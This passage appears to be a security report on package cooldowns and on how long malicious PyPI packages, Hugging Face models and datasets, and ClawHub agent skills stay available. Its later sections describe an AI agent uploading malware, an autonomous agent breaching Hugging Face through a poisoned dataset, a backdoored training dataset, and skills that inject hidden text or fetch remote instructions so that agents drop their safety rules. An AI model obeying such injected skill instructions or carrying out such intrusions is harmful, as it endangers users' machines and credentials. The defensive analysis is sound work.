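The usual tools each have their own setting.

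| Tool | Setting for a three-day wait | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| pip | `uploaded-prior-to = P3D` | Installation |
| uv | `exclude-newer = "P3D"` | Installation |
| pnpm | `minimumReleaseAge: 4320` (minutes) | Installation |
| Dependabot | `default-days: 3` | The proposal to update |

pip and uv both install Python packages from PyPI. uv already accepted a relative period such as "3 days" in spring 2026, while pip 26.0 accepted only a fixed date, which users had to recalculate. PyPI expected pip to accept relative periods from version 26.1. It recommends setting the cooldown once for the whole machine, so that it applies to every project.

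pnpm has had a one-day cooldown by default since version 11, but the default is loose. Since version 11.1.3, a cooldown that the user sets explicitly is strict, and pnpm also checks the versions already recorded in the project's lock file. Writing the default value into the configuration by hand therefore gives more protection than leaving it alone, which few users would guess.

Dependabot, GitHub's tool for keeping dependencies current, works at an earlier stage. It checks for new versions and opens a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can accept. In July, GitHub made a three-day wait the default (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). The wait delays only Dependabot's own pull requests and doesn't affect which version the installer picks when a developer adds a package by hand.

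A cooldown can also fail silently. In May 2026 a contributor to Nx, a tool for building software, installed a malicious package that was 77 minutes old. The project had configured a seven-day cooldown, but used a version of pnpm that was too old to support the setting and ignored it (Nesbitt, 2026, *Unfinished Work in Package Security*). The attacker stole credentials that later contributed to a malicious release of the project's editor extension.

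npm 12 now stops with an error when it finds a configuration setting it doesn't know, as Nesbitt (2026), in *this week in package management*, noted in July. That is a sensible change, although it can't make older installers any more careful. Anyone who relies on a cooldown should test it by asking for a release published that morning and checking that the installer refuses.

A company can enforce a waiting period without relying on each developer's installer by placing a server between its staff and the registries. Jurković (2026), in *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old*, describes one that holds back new npm and PyPI releases for seven days. In its first 12 days, it refused 71 downloads. Those he checked were ordinary releases of well-known tools. Because malware is rare, a working cooldown should block only ordinary releases on most days.

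### Who uses one

Renovate, another update tool, introduced a cooldown in 2019 because maintainers sometimes withdrew new npm versions, which could break projects that had already adopted them. Security became the main reason for cooldowns only after the hijacks of 2025.

Installers and update tools have since adopted the idea quickly. Nesbitt (2026), in *package manager trends*, found in September that cooldowns had appeared in more tools than any other feature he had followed over sixteen weeks. This doesn't show how many people use them, and the evidence on use is older.

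*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot. By the end of April 2026, ten months after GitHub released the cooldown option, 135 of them (9%) had adopted it, and none of those had abandoned it altogether. Among the configurations with a general delay, 64.3% used seven days.

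Of the 75 cooldown adoptions that Tanaka and colleagues attributed purely to security, 43 followed a warning from an automated checker that had found no cooldown in the configuration. The researchers excluded one further repository whose cooldown had no effect because its configuration used `default` instead of `default-days`, the key Dependabot requires.

The study covers some of the most popular public projects on GitHub, which may be more careful than most, and does not cover private companies. It also ends before Dependabot made a three-day delay its default, so the share of projects with some delay must now be far higher than 9%.

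Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) gives less direct evidence for companies, reporting that half of the organisations in its data had used at least one dependency within a day of its release. One such package is enough for an attack to succeed, but the figure doesn't show how often each organisation did this.

### Late fixes, patient attackers and missing testers

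A cooldown also delays good releases, including fixes for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Dependabot and Renovate therefore skip the wait for security updates. But they normally identify these updates from published advisories, so a fix without an advisory is delayed like any other release.

With pip and uv, the user can set the wait to zero for a single command. PyPI therefore advises combining a cooldown with a vulnerability scanner, so that users know which updates are urgent. An exception to the cooldown should cover only one exact version. Santos-Grueiro gives that advice for pnpm's proof-of-origin check, where a project that exempted all of axios to admit a genuine release would also have admitted the attacker's next release. The same reasoning applies to a cooldown.

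This leaves every team to decide for itself which new releases are safe enough to rush. Nesbitt would prefer a shared, funded service to review urgent fixes, and points to Debian, a Linux distribution that varies the waiting period for new packages by urgency. A shared service would spare thousands of teams from repeating the same review, but someone would have to pay for it.

Attackers may also delay their malware until the cooldown has passed, as Datadog expects some to do. GitHub concedes that its three-day cooldown does little against a dormant backdoor. This is the most serious weakness of cooldowns, because everyone with the same cooldown starts installing a release at about the same time if it hasn't been removed by then.

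Waiting also puts the attacker at risk of discovery. The malicious code usually has to be in the package from the first day, where scanners and researchers can read it even if it hasn't run. The real maintainers also have three days to notice a release they didn't make. In the agent-framework case, anyone comparing PyPI with Microsoft's repository could have seen the mismatch at once. An attacker can avoid some of this risk by having the package download its harmful code from a server later, as the PhantomRaven packages did on installation, but the download code remains visible.

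The third objection is that if malware is discovered only when it harms people, and everyone waits three days, then everyone will install it three days later. This assumes that malware is detected mainly through its victims. Automated scanners can check packages before anyone installs them, and they often flag malware within minutes or hours of upload.

The objection has some merit, however. Some of the 13 users who reported LiteLLM may have noticed the malware because they had installed the new release. If cooldowns had kept that release from most users, the first report might have come later. But the delay would have mattered less, because far fewer people would have been installing the release in the meantime.

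A cooldown works only if somebody finds the malware and the registry removes it before the wait ends. This gives the registry days rather than minutes to protect people who have set one, but everyone else still depends entirely on the registry's speed. PyPI's slowest cases in 2025 took up to four days after the report, so a three-day wait can end before the malware is removed. For most developers, a strict wait of three to seven days seems worthwhile, with a quick way to let urgent fixes through.

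### Adding malware to an old release

PyPI closed off a different attack in July 2026. A PyPI release can contain several files, such as a source archive and builds for particular operating systems or Python versions. Maintainers could previously add files to a release years after publishing it, and so could anyone who stole their credentials.

A company might always install version 2.1 of a library because it has worked well for three years. An attacker with the library's publishing token could have left the existing files alone and added a malicious one to version 2.1, built for the company's version of Python. The installer might then have chosen that file. Pinning the version wouldn't have helped, and neither would a cooldown based on the release's age. A lock file with hashes would have blocked the new file, because its hash wouldn't have matched.

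PyPI now rejects new files for any release more than 14 days old. It knew of no attacker who had added files to an old release, and thought this was only because attackers hadn't realised they could.

The idea of blocking new files on old releases dates from January 2024. It stalled because some projects added files to old releases when a new version of Python came out, and it was revived after the LiteLLM and telnyx attacks. PyPI then checked how many projects the rule would inconvenience and found that only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had added a file for Python 3.14 more than two weeks after the original release. Those projects now have to publish a new version instead.

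The rule doesn't stop somebody with a stolen token from publishing a new release, as happened with LiteLLM, or from adding a file to a release during its first 14 days. It should make the clean-up after a hijack easier, because administrators no longer have to wonder whether a three-year-old release has gained a malicious file. PyPI warns users not to rely on the rule yet, because their tools can't check whether a release is closed to new files.

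## How long malicious models, datasets and agent skills stay available

PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, but the owner of a Hugging Face model can replace its files at any time. A model's upload date may therefore be a poor guide to when it became dangerous.

The lack of published figures is a bigger obstacle to measuring exposure on model hubs. PyPI has published how long it takes to respond to malware reports, but Hugging Face, Ollama and ClawHub don't appear to publish anything similar. The evidence for these three therefore consists of individual cases, reported mostly by the people who found the malware.

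Those people know when they found it and usually when they reported it, but they may learn of its removal only when they notice that the page is gone. As with the npm campaigns, these cases aren't a representative sample, so averaging them would not give a typical time.

### Two removals within a day

On the afternoon of 7 May 2026, HiddenLayer, a company that secures AI systems, found malware in one of the top trending repositories on Hugging Face. The repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The attacker copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole browser passwords, Discord credentials and cryptocurrency wallets.

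HiddenLayer reported the repository that same afternoon and published a warning, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), while people could still download the files. Hugging Face had removed the repository by the time HiddenLayer updated the warning at 04:14 Pacific time on 8 May. The removal therefore came less than a day after the report, and possibly only a few hours after it.

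HiddenLayer reports that the repository gained about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, a figure The Hacker News repeated. This interval is different from the exposure time, which is unknown because HiddenLayer doesn't give an upload time.

The popularity was mostly fake. Of the 667 likes, 657 came from accounts whose names followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. HiddenLayer also considers the download count "almost certainly artificially inflated". The rate supports this, since 244,000 downloads in 18 hours is about 226 a minute for an obscure new repository. That is more than a quarter of the rate for the hijacked versions of LiteLLM, which build systems were already installing automatically. The number of victims is unknown and could be a tiny fraction of the download count. The inflated figures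 still did harm by helping to put the repository on the trending list, where real users would see it.

HiddenLayer then found six more repositories, all under the account anthfu, that had been on the hub since 24 April. Their script used the same web address as the fake Privacy Filter to fetch commands. They had been up for about two weeks without a public warning, and HiddenLayer gives no removal dates. If somebody had reported them in April, Hugging Face could have searched new uploads for the address and might have stopped the fake Privacy Filter before it became popular.

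Hugging Face also acted within a day when an AI agent published 13 repositories from a single account on 24 November. The security company JFrog investigated them, and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises its findings. The agent was ARTEX, an attack tool running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It uploaded a fake Llama model designed to steal passwords and keys from any server that loaded it. Fourteen seconds later, the malware ran on the agent's own machine and sent the agent's OpenAI key and database password to Hugging Face.

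Only two of the 13 repositories were fake models meant for victims. Nine were malformed test uploads, and the other two were meant to hold stolen data. JFrog found no sign that the malware had sent back data from anyone else's machine.

The same account uploaded a second fake model under a new name five hours after the first. Hugging Face had evidently not suspended the account by then, so the first model may have been available for more than five hours. The second model contained only Python code and no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning on it. JFrog supplies one of the scanners that Hugging Face runs on uploads, which may explain how its researchers found the campaign on its first day. An outsider might have taken longer to find the same repositories.

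### Malware that went unnoticed for days

On Friday 27 March 2026, somebody uploaded a model to Hugging Face labelled as part of Qwen2, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. It had no real weights. Loading its one malicious file opened a reverse shell to a rented Amazon server in Singapore, according to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026). Researchers found the model and reported it on Monday 30 March, after 108 downloads.

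Hugging Face's scanners had either found no problem or not yet checked the file. The attacker had used an old PyTorch file layout that PyTorch could still open but the scanners couldn't read. Even a crude check of the file's size would have caught it, because a Qwen2 model with the dimensions given in the repository's configuration file needs about 300 MB of weights, and this file was 10.2 KB.

This is one of the two models from the spring scan that Ali and Case count as real-world malware. Its detection time, three days, is the clearest of any model here. The response time is less certain. The researchers describe the model as already removed in an account dated 30 March, which suggests that Hugging Face acted the same day, but they may have added that line later.

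The five malicious models in Düzgün's scan of 26 November went unnoticed for about as long or longer. All five were GGUF files, a format people use to run language models on their own computers. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the account timdedid uploaded three of them on 21 and 22 November. Another account, Mir2k, uploaded the two with the hidden trojan on 22 and 24 November.

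All five models were still online on 27 November, when Düzgün published his findings. Faisal reported the next day that Hugging Face had disabled them, and KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) confirmed this on 29 November by querying the site's API. The timdedid models were therefore available there for between five and seven days, and the Mir2k models for between three and six. A copy of one timdedid model remained on Ollama after Hugging Face disabled the original.

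It is unclear when Hugging Face first heard about the models. If it learned of them from Düzgün's post, it took less than two days to respond. In that time the download count rose from 2,428 to 2,807. Some of those 379 downloads probably came from researchers who had read the post and wanted to examine the malware.

A single scan at upload isn't enough, because a model's files can be changed later. A check of the chat templates in Mir2k's models on 22 November would have found nothing wrong. On 26 November, Mir2k changed the templates so that the model would begin every answer with a command that unpacked the trojan.

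Mir2k's first new template looked for the model file in one fixed download folder, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). About nine hours later, Mir2k replaced it with one that searched the user's whole profile. The uploader of the fake Qwen2 model had similarly made 12 recorded changes over two days. Attackers apparently debug their malware on the hub, and each revision gives a scanner another chance to catch it.

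Hugging Face rescans a repository after each change, but a rescan helps only if the scanner can detect the problem. ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus engines and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files. KIberblick adds that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, and the weights of a nine-billion-parameter model, like one of Mir2k's, are normally larger.

The scan found five malicious models among 3.27 million, but malware is more common on Hugging Face than that result suggests. Düzgün looked only for poisoned chat templates and programs hidden behind the weights, among models available on one day in late November. The count leaves out malicious pickle files, malicious Python code and any model that Hugging Face had already removed.

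### Warnings, and copies from other accounts

In May 2026, *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) described the repository test-lora-weights, which people could still download even though Hugging Face had already marked it as unsafe. When Ali loaded its files in a controlled environment, they ran commands to identify the machine, read a system file that lists user accounts, collected environment variables (settings that often include passwords and access keys) and connected to outside servers.

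Ali reported the repository to Hugging Face on 5 May and recommended removing it. The upload and removal dates aren't public, so the exposure time and response time are unknown. But the case shows that files can stay available after a scanner flags them. Hugging Face's own scanner had flagged these files, and a member of staff still had to decide that the flag was right.

Ali and Case found that nearly all such flags are false alarms, so Hugging Face has a decent reason not to block every flagged file automatically. The name "test-lora-weights" could also suggest a harmless experiment.

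Removing a malicious repository quickly may achieve little if the attacker publishes more. In October 2026, Pluto Security described 31 malicious repositories published through seven Hugging Face accounts. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026) summarises the findings. The campaign began in September and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards. Its repositories posed as small test versions of Qwen2. If a server's owner had turned on `trust_remote_code`, the repository's Python code installed a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker. Some versions also opened a reverse shell.

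Pluto found the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. After complaints, Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese model hub, removed the linked accounts. Within days, 19 new repositories appeared. The attacker later published a version that could escape a container (the isolated environment in which servers often run such software) and take over the whole machine.

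By 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the most popular repository, qwen2-tiny, but a copy from another account was still available. Hugging Face could have found the copy by comparing files in other repositories with those it had just blocked, provided the attacker hadn't altered the copy. Its scanners had missed the original, whose malicious code was ordinary Python in an ordinary file.

qwen2-tiny had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, close to 90% of the campaign's total. Pluto estimates that the attacker's main wallet earned about $5,000, or roughly 18 cents per qwen2-tiny download, which is a poor return from servers with expensive graphics cards. Most of the downloads probably never led to a lasting infection. Pluto observed nine machines, apparently in the same cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed.

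### Datasets

The term "malicious dataset" can refer to a dataset that attacks the computer that loads it, or to one containing examples that teach a model to misbehave, which is known as poisoning. It can also refer to a dataset published to help people strip a model's safeguards, which does what its users want.

The best-documented attack on a computer that loaded a dataset was against Hugging Face itself. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system used a malicious dataset to break into part of the company's internal network, as the company confirms in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

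The attacker exploited two faults in the software that Hugging Face's servers use to process datasets automatically. One involved a type of loading script that can fetch and run code. The other let the attacker insert code through a template in the dataset's configuration. Once the code was running on a processing machine, the attacker collected credentials and spent a weekend moving through several internal systems. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets or Spaces.

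Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026) dates the attacker's first access to 9 July and last action to 13 July. The company wrote in its disclosure on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, so the attacker probably had access for about four days. Hugging Face closed both routes and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

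The disclosure doesn't give a removal date for the dataset, but the date would matter less than usual here, because the break-in happened as soon as Hugging Face's own software processed the dataset and didn't require any user to download it. A hub that automatically opens files that strangers upload needs to do so on a machine where malicious code can't reach anything valuable.

The most detailed dated account of poisoned training data comes from an anonymous blogger and is unverified. *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset* (theguptalog, 2026) describes uploading 1,050 examples of Python code in October 2025, 50 of which contained a backdoor. Those 50 defined a function that would run text as a command if the text included a particular comment, so a model trained on the dataset might learn to write the same unsafe function. The blogger counted 2,400 downloads over six months and reported the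 dataset to Hugging Face in April 2026. Hugging Face removed it within 48 hours.

Several details cast doubt on the story. The dataset's page no longer exists, and the post's picture of it is an AI-generated mock-up. The post wrongly claims that loading a dataset runs its code by default, although the datasets library had dropped loading scripts. The blogger also couldn't find a way to look at sample rows, even though Hugging Face has a data viewer.

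If the story is true, the detection time was about six months and the response time two days. Detection might have taken much longer if the uploader had not revealed the problem. A malware scanner would probably not have helped, because the examples were only text and could do harm only after somebody trained a model on them and used the code it wrote. The blogger doesn't know whether that ever happened.

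Datasets for stripping safeguards typically pair harmful requests with obliging answers, which teaches a model trained on them to stop refusing. They pose no threat to the computer that loads them, so Hugging Face would have to judge them under its content policy. It presumably did the same with the offensive hacking model that Stokel-Walker reported it took down in October. There seem to be no published removal times for such datasets.

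Criminals also use datasets just to store data. Satou (2026), in *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend*, found that a malicious npm package was uploading the data it stole to private Hugging Face datasets. These datasets don't endanger people browsing the hub, who can't see them. Outside researchers can learn of them only by analyzing the malware that writes to them, so they can't easily check when, or whether, Hugging Face removes them.

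### Agent skills

ClawHub had its first large malware campaign in early 2026. OpenSourceMalware documented more than 30 malicious skills, Koi Security counted 341, and Li and colleagues put the February total at 1,184 or more. The security company Acronis separately counted 575 malicious skills from 13 accounts, according to VPNCentral's *Hackers abuse Hugging Face and ClawHub to spread malware through AI tools* (2026).

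The counts of malicious skills on ClawHub rose from 341 to 1,184, but researchers counted at different times and by different rules, and a running total can include skills that ClawHub has already removed. The rise therefore doesn't mean that ClawHub was falling behind, and none of these totals measures how many malicious skills were available on a given day.

Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at the security company Snyk come closest to measuring removal. Their *Technical Report* (2026) uses a historical copy of ClawHub, which let them count skills that had since disappeared. They confirmed by hand that 76 skills were malicious. On 5 February, 8 of those were still available and 68 (89%) were gone.

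That share is encouraging but, like the removal shares for npm and PyPI, it doesn't measure how long the skills stayed available. Some uploaders may also have withdrawn their own skills. The researchers hadn't had time to review every skill their scanner flagged, so other malicious skills may have been available too.

Some of the eight skills still available resembled malware that OpenSourceMalware or Snyk had already described publicly. Two came from an account called zaycv and fit a pattern that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues link to someone who had used a program to create more than 40 such skills. ClawHub had either not connected those two with the rest or not acted on the connection.

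Two other skills that remained available were less clearly malicious. They did nothing malicious in the ordinary sense, but they inserted hidden characters into every message the agent sent and tried to get it to abandon its safety rules. A reviewer could reasonably hesitate over them, as npm's staff once did over rsa-compat.

The 575 skills Acronis counted came from 13 accounts, an average of about 44 each. Suspending those accounts and hiding everything they had published would probably be faster than reviewing the skills individually, and would take far less work. This wouldn't have helped npm much in August, when the attacker spread more than 700 packages across many accounts, and skill attackers could start doing the same.

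A later campaign based on skills ran throughout July 2026. According to Li and colleagues, it reached more than 1.7 million installations, or about 55,000 a day, before anybody disrupted it, and it stole cloud credentials, login keys and the tokens that developers use to publish packages. The installation count may be too high, since Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that attackers can inflate download figures for skills too. How long any one skill stayed available is unclear, and some copies may have remained after the campaign was disrupted.

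Some skills also tell the agent to fetch new instructions from a website each time they run, which makes their exposure time hard to define. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found such outside dependencies in 2.9% of all the ClawHub skills they scanned and 21% of the confirmed malicious ones. One skill, for the AI-agent social network Moltbook, had agents check for updated instructions at regular intervals. Moltbook's operator could therefore have changed what those agents did without altering anything on ClawHub.

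The fake Privacy Filter had the same property, because its script fetched the command to run from a public website. The attacker could have left a harmless command there for a month, then replaced it with a malicious one in a minute. Mir2k, by contrast, had to change files on Hugging Face, which left a dated record. When the malicious part is on an outside server, the hub has no record of when the danger began, and a reviewer who checks the artifact while that server is returning something harmless may clear it.

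### The known dates

The table gives what is known about each case, with blanks where a date or count is missing. Dates are in 2026 unless marked.

| Artifact | Upload | Discovery | Report | Containment | Downloads | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned code dataset (unverified) | Oct 2025 | | Apr | Within 48 hours of the report | 2,400 | theguptalog |
| 76 ClawHub skills | | By 5 Feb | | 68 gone by 5 Feb | | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues |
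| Fake Qwen2 with reverse shell | 27 Mar | 30 Mar | 30 Mar | | 108 | *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* |
| Six anthfu repositories | 24 Apr | By 8 May | | | | HiddenLayer |
| test-lora-weights | | | 5 May | | | Ali |
| Fake Privacy Filter | | 7 May | 7 May | By 8 May | About 244,000, inflated | HiddenLayer |
| Dataset used to breach Hugging Face | By 9 July | Week of 13 July | | | | Hugging Face |
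| qwen2-tiny | | | | By 31 Oct | 28,412 | Antipov |
| 13 repositories from an AI agent | 24 Nov | 24 Nov | | 24 Nov | | ThreatRoundup |
| Three timdedid models | 21–22 Nov | 26 Nov | | 27 or 28 Nov | 482 by 27 Nov | Faisal, ThreatRoundup |
| Two Mir2k models | 22 and 24 Nov, armed 26 Nov | 26 Nov | | 27 or 28 Nov | 1,946 by 27 Nov | KIberblick, ThreatRoundup |

Only the poisoned dataset and the fake Privacy Filter have both a report date and a containment date, and the account of the dataset is unverified. That leaves one reasonably solid response time for a model, which is known only to be less than a day. One case is too few to judge whether Hugging Face responds faster or slower than PyPI, which dealt with 92% of its 2025 reports within 24 hours.

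The cases give better evidence on detection. It took three days for anyone to find the fake Qwen2 model, two to five days for Düzgün to find the GGUF models, and about two weeks for HiddenLayer to find the six anthfu repositories. Hugging Face's response seems to have taken less time in the cases where it can be estimated. For malware that nobody has noticed, earlier detection would probably shorten the time it stays available more than a quicker reply from Hugging Face would. This doesn't apply to test-lora-weights, which the hub's scanner had flagged before Ali's report.

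Security researchers reported most of these artifacts with evidence, and their findings often received publicity afterward. An ordinary user who chooses "other" on Hugging Face's report form may wait longer. The 146 malicious models that Ali and Case found between March and August would be a fairer sample, because a single tool selected them regardless of newsworthiness. Hugging Face could make that sample useful by publishing when it received a report on each model and when it blocked the download.

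Any such list would also need a rule for whether to count copies separately or as one piece of malware. Many of the 31 fake Qwen2 repositories may have lasted only days, but one account or another offered the malware from some point in September until at least the end of October.

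## What remains after an artifact is removed

When a registry deletes a package or disables a model, it stops supplying the files, but copies that other people have already made remain. The registry's staff can rarely delete those copies, and each copy's owner has to learn that it is dangerous before doing anything about it.

| Where a copy survives | Who can clear it | How they would find out |
|---|---|---|
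| Public mirror | The mirror's operator | A comparison with the registry's current list, or a message from a researcher |
| Company cache | The company's administrators | A check of the cache against published advisories |
| Lock file that names the bad version | The project's maintainers | A failed installation, or a tool that checks the file against advisories |
| Container image | Whoever builds the image | A scan of the packages inside it |
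| Compressed or converted model | The account that published it, or the hub's staff | A user's report, or the hub's own search for copies |
| Another model hub | That hub's staff | Usually a report from outside |
| Infected machine | Its owner | An advisory, the news, or signs of the infection |

### Mirrors and company caches

Many PyPI mirrors run bandersnatch, a program that copies the registry's files to another server. PyPI numbers its changes, and bandersnatch records the last number it processed. On its next run, it looks up which projects have changed since then and downloads their new files. If PyPI has deleted a project, there is nothing to download, so bandersnatch leaves the old files on the mirror.

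A mirror's operator has to clear removed packages with a separate command. In the current version of bandersnatch, `delete` removes a named package, and `verify --delete` checks the mirror's files and removes packages that are no longer active.

In the feature request *Enhance bandersnatch mirror to optionally delete packages detected as no longer found*, a mirror operator describes the malicious package tohoku-tus-iot-automation. The mirror copied it on 6 March, and by the next day bandersnatch had detected that PyPI had removed it. The copy stayed on the mirror for another eleven days, until staff came across it while troubleshooting and deleted it by hand.

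The operator asked why bandersnatch couldn't delete such packages automatically. One reason for caution is that PyPI lets owners delete their own projects, so a mirror that copied every deletion would also remove harmless packages that people still need. The operator can't tell from a package's disappearance alone why it was deleted.

*IntelliRadar* (2024) points out that PyPI does not formally notify mirrors when it removes malware. The study searched popular Chinese mirrors for packages that public reports had identified as malicious and found more than 1,000. People had downloaded one of them, gkjzjh146, from the mirrors over 600 times.

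The larger figure of more than 4,500 comes from *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, which used its own detector on six mirrors. That total is the sum of the counts for each mirror, so a package on four mirrors counts four times. Tencent's mirror had 1,225 malicious packages and Douban's had 1,219, while two university mirrors, Tsinghua and BFSU, had 1,039 and 1,034. The similar counts suggest that these mirrors held many of the same packages, and there could be as few as 1,225 different packages in total.

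The leftover packages had more than 200,000 downloads, though some presumably came from researchers and scanners. Huawei's mirror had only two malicious packages and Aliyun's had one, so a mirror can evidently largely avoid the problem. Tsinghua and Tencent removed their malicious packages after the researchers contacted them.

Other services that copy PyPI have chosen different policies. Nuttall announced in *New features* that piwheels, which builds Python packages for Raspberry Pi computers, would start handling PyPI's deletions. StableBuild keeps deleted packages so that its customers' software continues to build. In the forum thread *An index for deleted PyPI packages / versions*, a participant noted that most open-source licences let anyone who receives the code redistribute it. PyPI can therefore ask such a service to remove a malicious package but may have little legal power to require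 it.

A company cache usually holds much less than a public mirror. In the read-through mode that velodex's *From bandersnatch* describes, the cache stores a package only after somebody requests it. If a malicious package is in such a cache, someone at the company has probably installed it. Administrators should look up who requested it before clearing the cache.

PyPI's own storage can also keep a copy. Marshall (2026) uploaded a test package, deleted it, and found the file still available at its direct address on PyPI's file server. Deletion had removed only the entry that leads installers to the file. Marshall deleted the package as its owner, and an administrator's removal of malware may work differently.

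### Lock files and container images

A lock file may still name a malicious version that the registry has deleted, though the file itself contains no malware. Installation then normally fails with an error, which is a nuisance but safe, and prompts somebody to find out why.

Installing a removed package may still succeed if the company's cache or mirror has kept the file. The hash in the project's lock file won't prevent this, because it confirms only that the file matches the one the project recorded, which was the malicious one. An installer can also still fetch a release that its owner has yanked but not deleted if a lock file names that exact version.

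A container image is a packaged copy of a program with everything it needs to run, including its installed packages. Starting a container from the image doesn't involve PyPI, so a company can keep starting infected containers for months after PyPI has deleted the package. To remove the package, the company has to rebuild the image with a clean version and replace every container made from the old one. Build tools often reuse parts of the previous image to save time, so the bad package may come back unless the rebuild starts from scratch.

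### Copies of models

Users of model hubs frequently republish one another's models. They often compress the weights first by storing each number less precisely, which lets a large model run on an ordinary computer.

The best measurements of this copying concern uncensored models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identifies 3,471 originals published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed redistributions. The researchers found 17,727 candidate repositories by searching for telltale keywords and going through the output of 15 prolific producers. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the candidates, but no human checked its accuracy, so the counts are approximate.

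Each original has 2.4 compressed copies on average, so if Hugging Face removes only the original, it removes about 30% of the repositories that offer the model. But the 192 originals from one producer, huihui-ai, had roughly 1,800 copies by other accounts, or more than nine each, while the remaining originals averaged just under two.

10a Labs concludes that removing original models does little to reduce their availability, and that supply is more concentrated among the accounts that copy them. Three of these accounts published 52% of the compressed copies. One of them, Triangle104, has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. The researchers argue that the models persist as copies elsewhere, which is likely, but they don't say how many of the 936 do.

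Banning a whole account can also remove thousands of models that nobody had complained about. Another of the three accounts has published more than 26,000 models, and only a small share of them are uncensored.

These figures don't apply to models that contain malware. The change that makes a model uncensored is in the weights, so ordinary compression usually preserves it. Malware is more often elsewhere in the file or repository, so converting a malicious pickle file to safetensors normally removes the harmful code, although the person doing the conversion may run that code by opening the original.

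The five GGUF models from November show two ways malicious content could pass into copies of a model. In the Mir2k models, the trojan came after the weights, in a part of the file that programs for running models don't read. An exact copy would include it, but Düzgün published a tool that rebuilds the file with the same weights but without the trojan. A poisoned chat template could spread more easily, because people who convert a model usually keep its template.

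People are used to downloading compressed copies of models from strangers, which also helps attackers disguise infected ones. One infected model was named Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF, like an ordinary compressed copy of a huihui-ai model.

The clearest case of malware surviving on another hub is the timdedid model qwen3-1.7b-cyber on Ollama. On 29 November, after Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, KIberblick found that the model was still available on Ollama, with 173 downloads. The journalists identified it without downloading it by requesting its manifest, which lists the model's files and their hashes. One hash matched that of a malicious file Düzgün had described.

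Ollama's staff could have made the same comparison as soon as Düzgün published the hash, because the attacker hadn't altered the file.

### How a removal is announced

People who still have copies of a removed artifact can't act on the removal unless they hear about it. For packages, the main announcement is an advisory in the OSV format, which lists the registry, the package and the affected versions in standard fields. A company's software can compare those fields with a list of what the company has installed. If an advisory turns out to be wrong, its publisher can mark it as withdrawn.

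Several organisations publish records of malicious packages. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, maintains a public collection of reports whose identifiers begin with "MAL". GitHub issues malware advisories, mostly for npm packages. PyPI's incident report on LiteLLM refers users to an advisory numbered PYSEC-2026-2. The OSV database collects records from these sources.

Twinkle, an AI agent that wrote a guest post for a security blog, downloaded all the npm and PyPI records in May 2026. A keyword search classified about 214,000 of the 219,201 npm records and about 12,000 of the 20,072 PyPI records as being about malicious packages. The counts are rough, but they suggest that the npm part of the database mainly records malware. Anyone can download it for free.

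Since August 2025, installers and mirrors have also been able to read in PyPI's listing whether a project is active, archived or quarantined (PyPI, 2025). *Project Status Markers*, the standard in the Python Packaging User Guide, lets installers warn users about a quarantined project, which at least explains why the installation failed.

A mirror's operator could use this status to hide a project as soon as PyPI quarantines it. But the standard doesn't require that, and PyPI doesn't publish its reasons for a quarantine. Both the quarantine and the status apply to the whole project, so they can't mark a single hijacked release. Deleting the project also removes its status, so the operator of a mirror that missed the quarantine can tell only that the project is gone.

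In the forum discussion of *PEP 792*, the proposal behind the standard, one reviewer worried that marking some projects as unsafe would encourage people to think everything else on PyPI is safe.

Models don't seem to have an equivalent. Hugging Face's API reports that a repository is disabled, but a program has to know which repository to ask about. No public feed appears to list the names, revisions and hashes of malicious models in a standard form. Düzgün published the hashes of the November models in a blog post, and anyone who had downloaded one had to come across the post or the news coverage to learn it was malicious.

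Such a feed would have to identify files by hash as well as by name, because a model's files can change and other accounts can publish the same file under new names.

### When somebody else takes the name

Removing an artifact can let somebody else take its name, even though old programs and instructions still use that name. Registries usually prevent this after they remove malware. npm publishes a placeholder under the name, and PyPI's administrators often bar its reuse. Attackers then have to publish a slightly altered package under a new name. *OSS Malicious Package Analysis in the Wild* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that this is common.

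Names are less protected when an owner deletes a legitimate project. An attacker can register the deleted package's name and publish malware under it to everyone who still installs the package. The security company JFrog called this attack "Revival Hijack" and estimated that it threatened up to 22,000 PyPI packages, according to ITPro's *New Revival Hijack technique leaves 22,000 PyPI projects vulnerable to attacks*.

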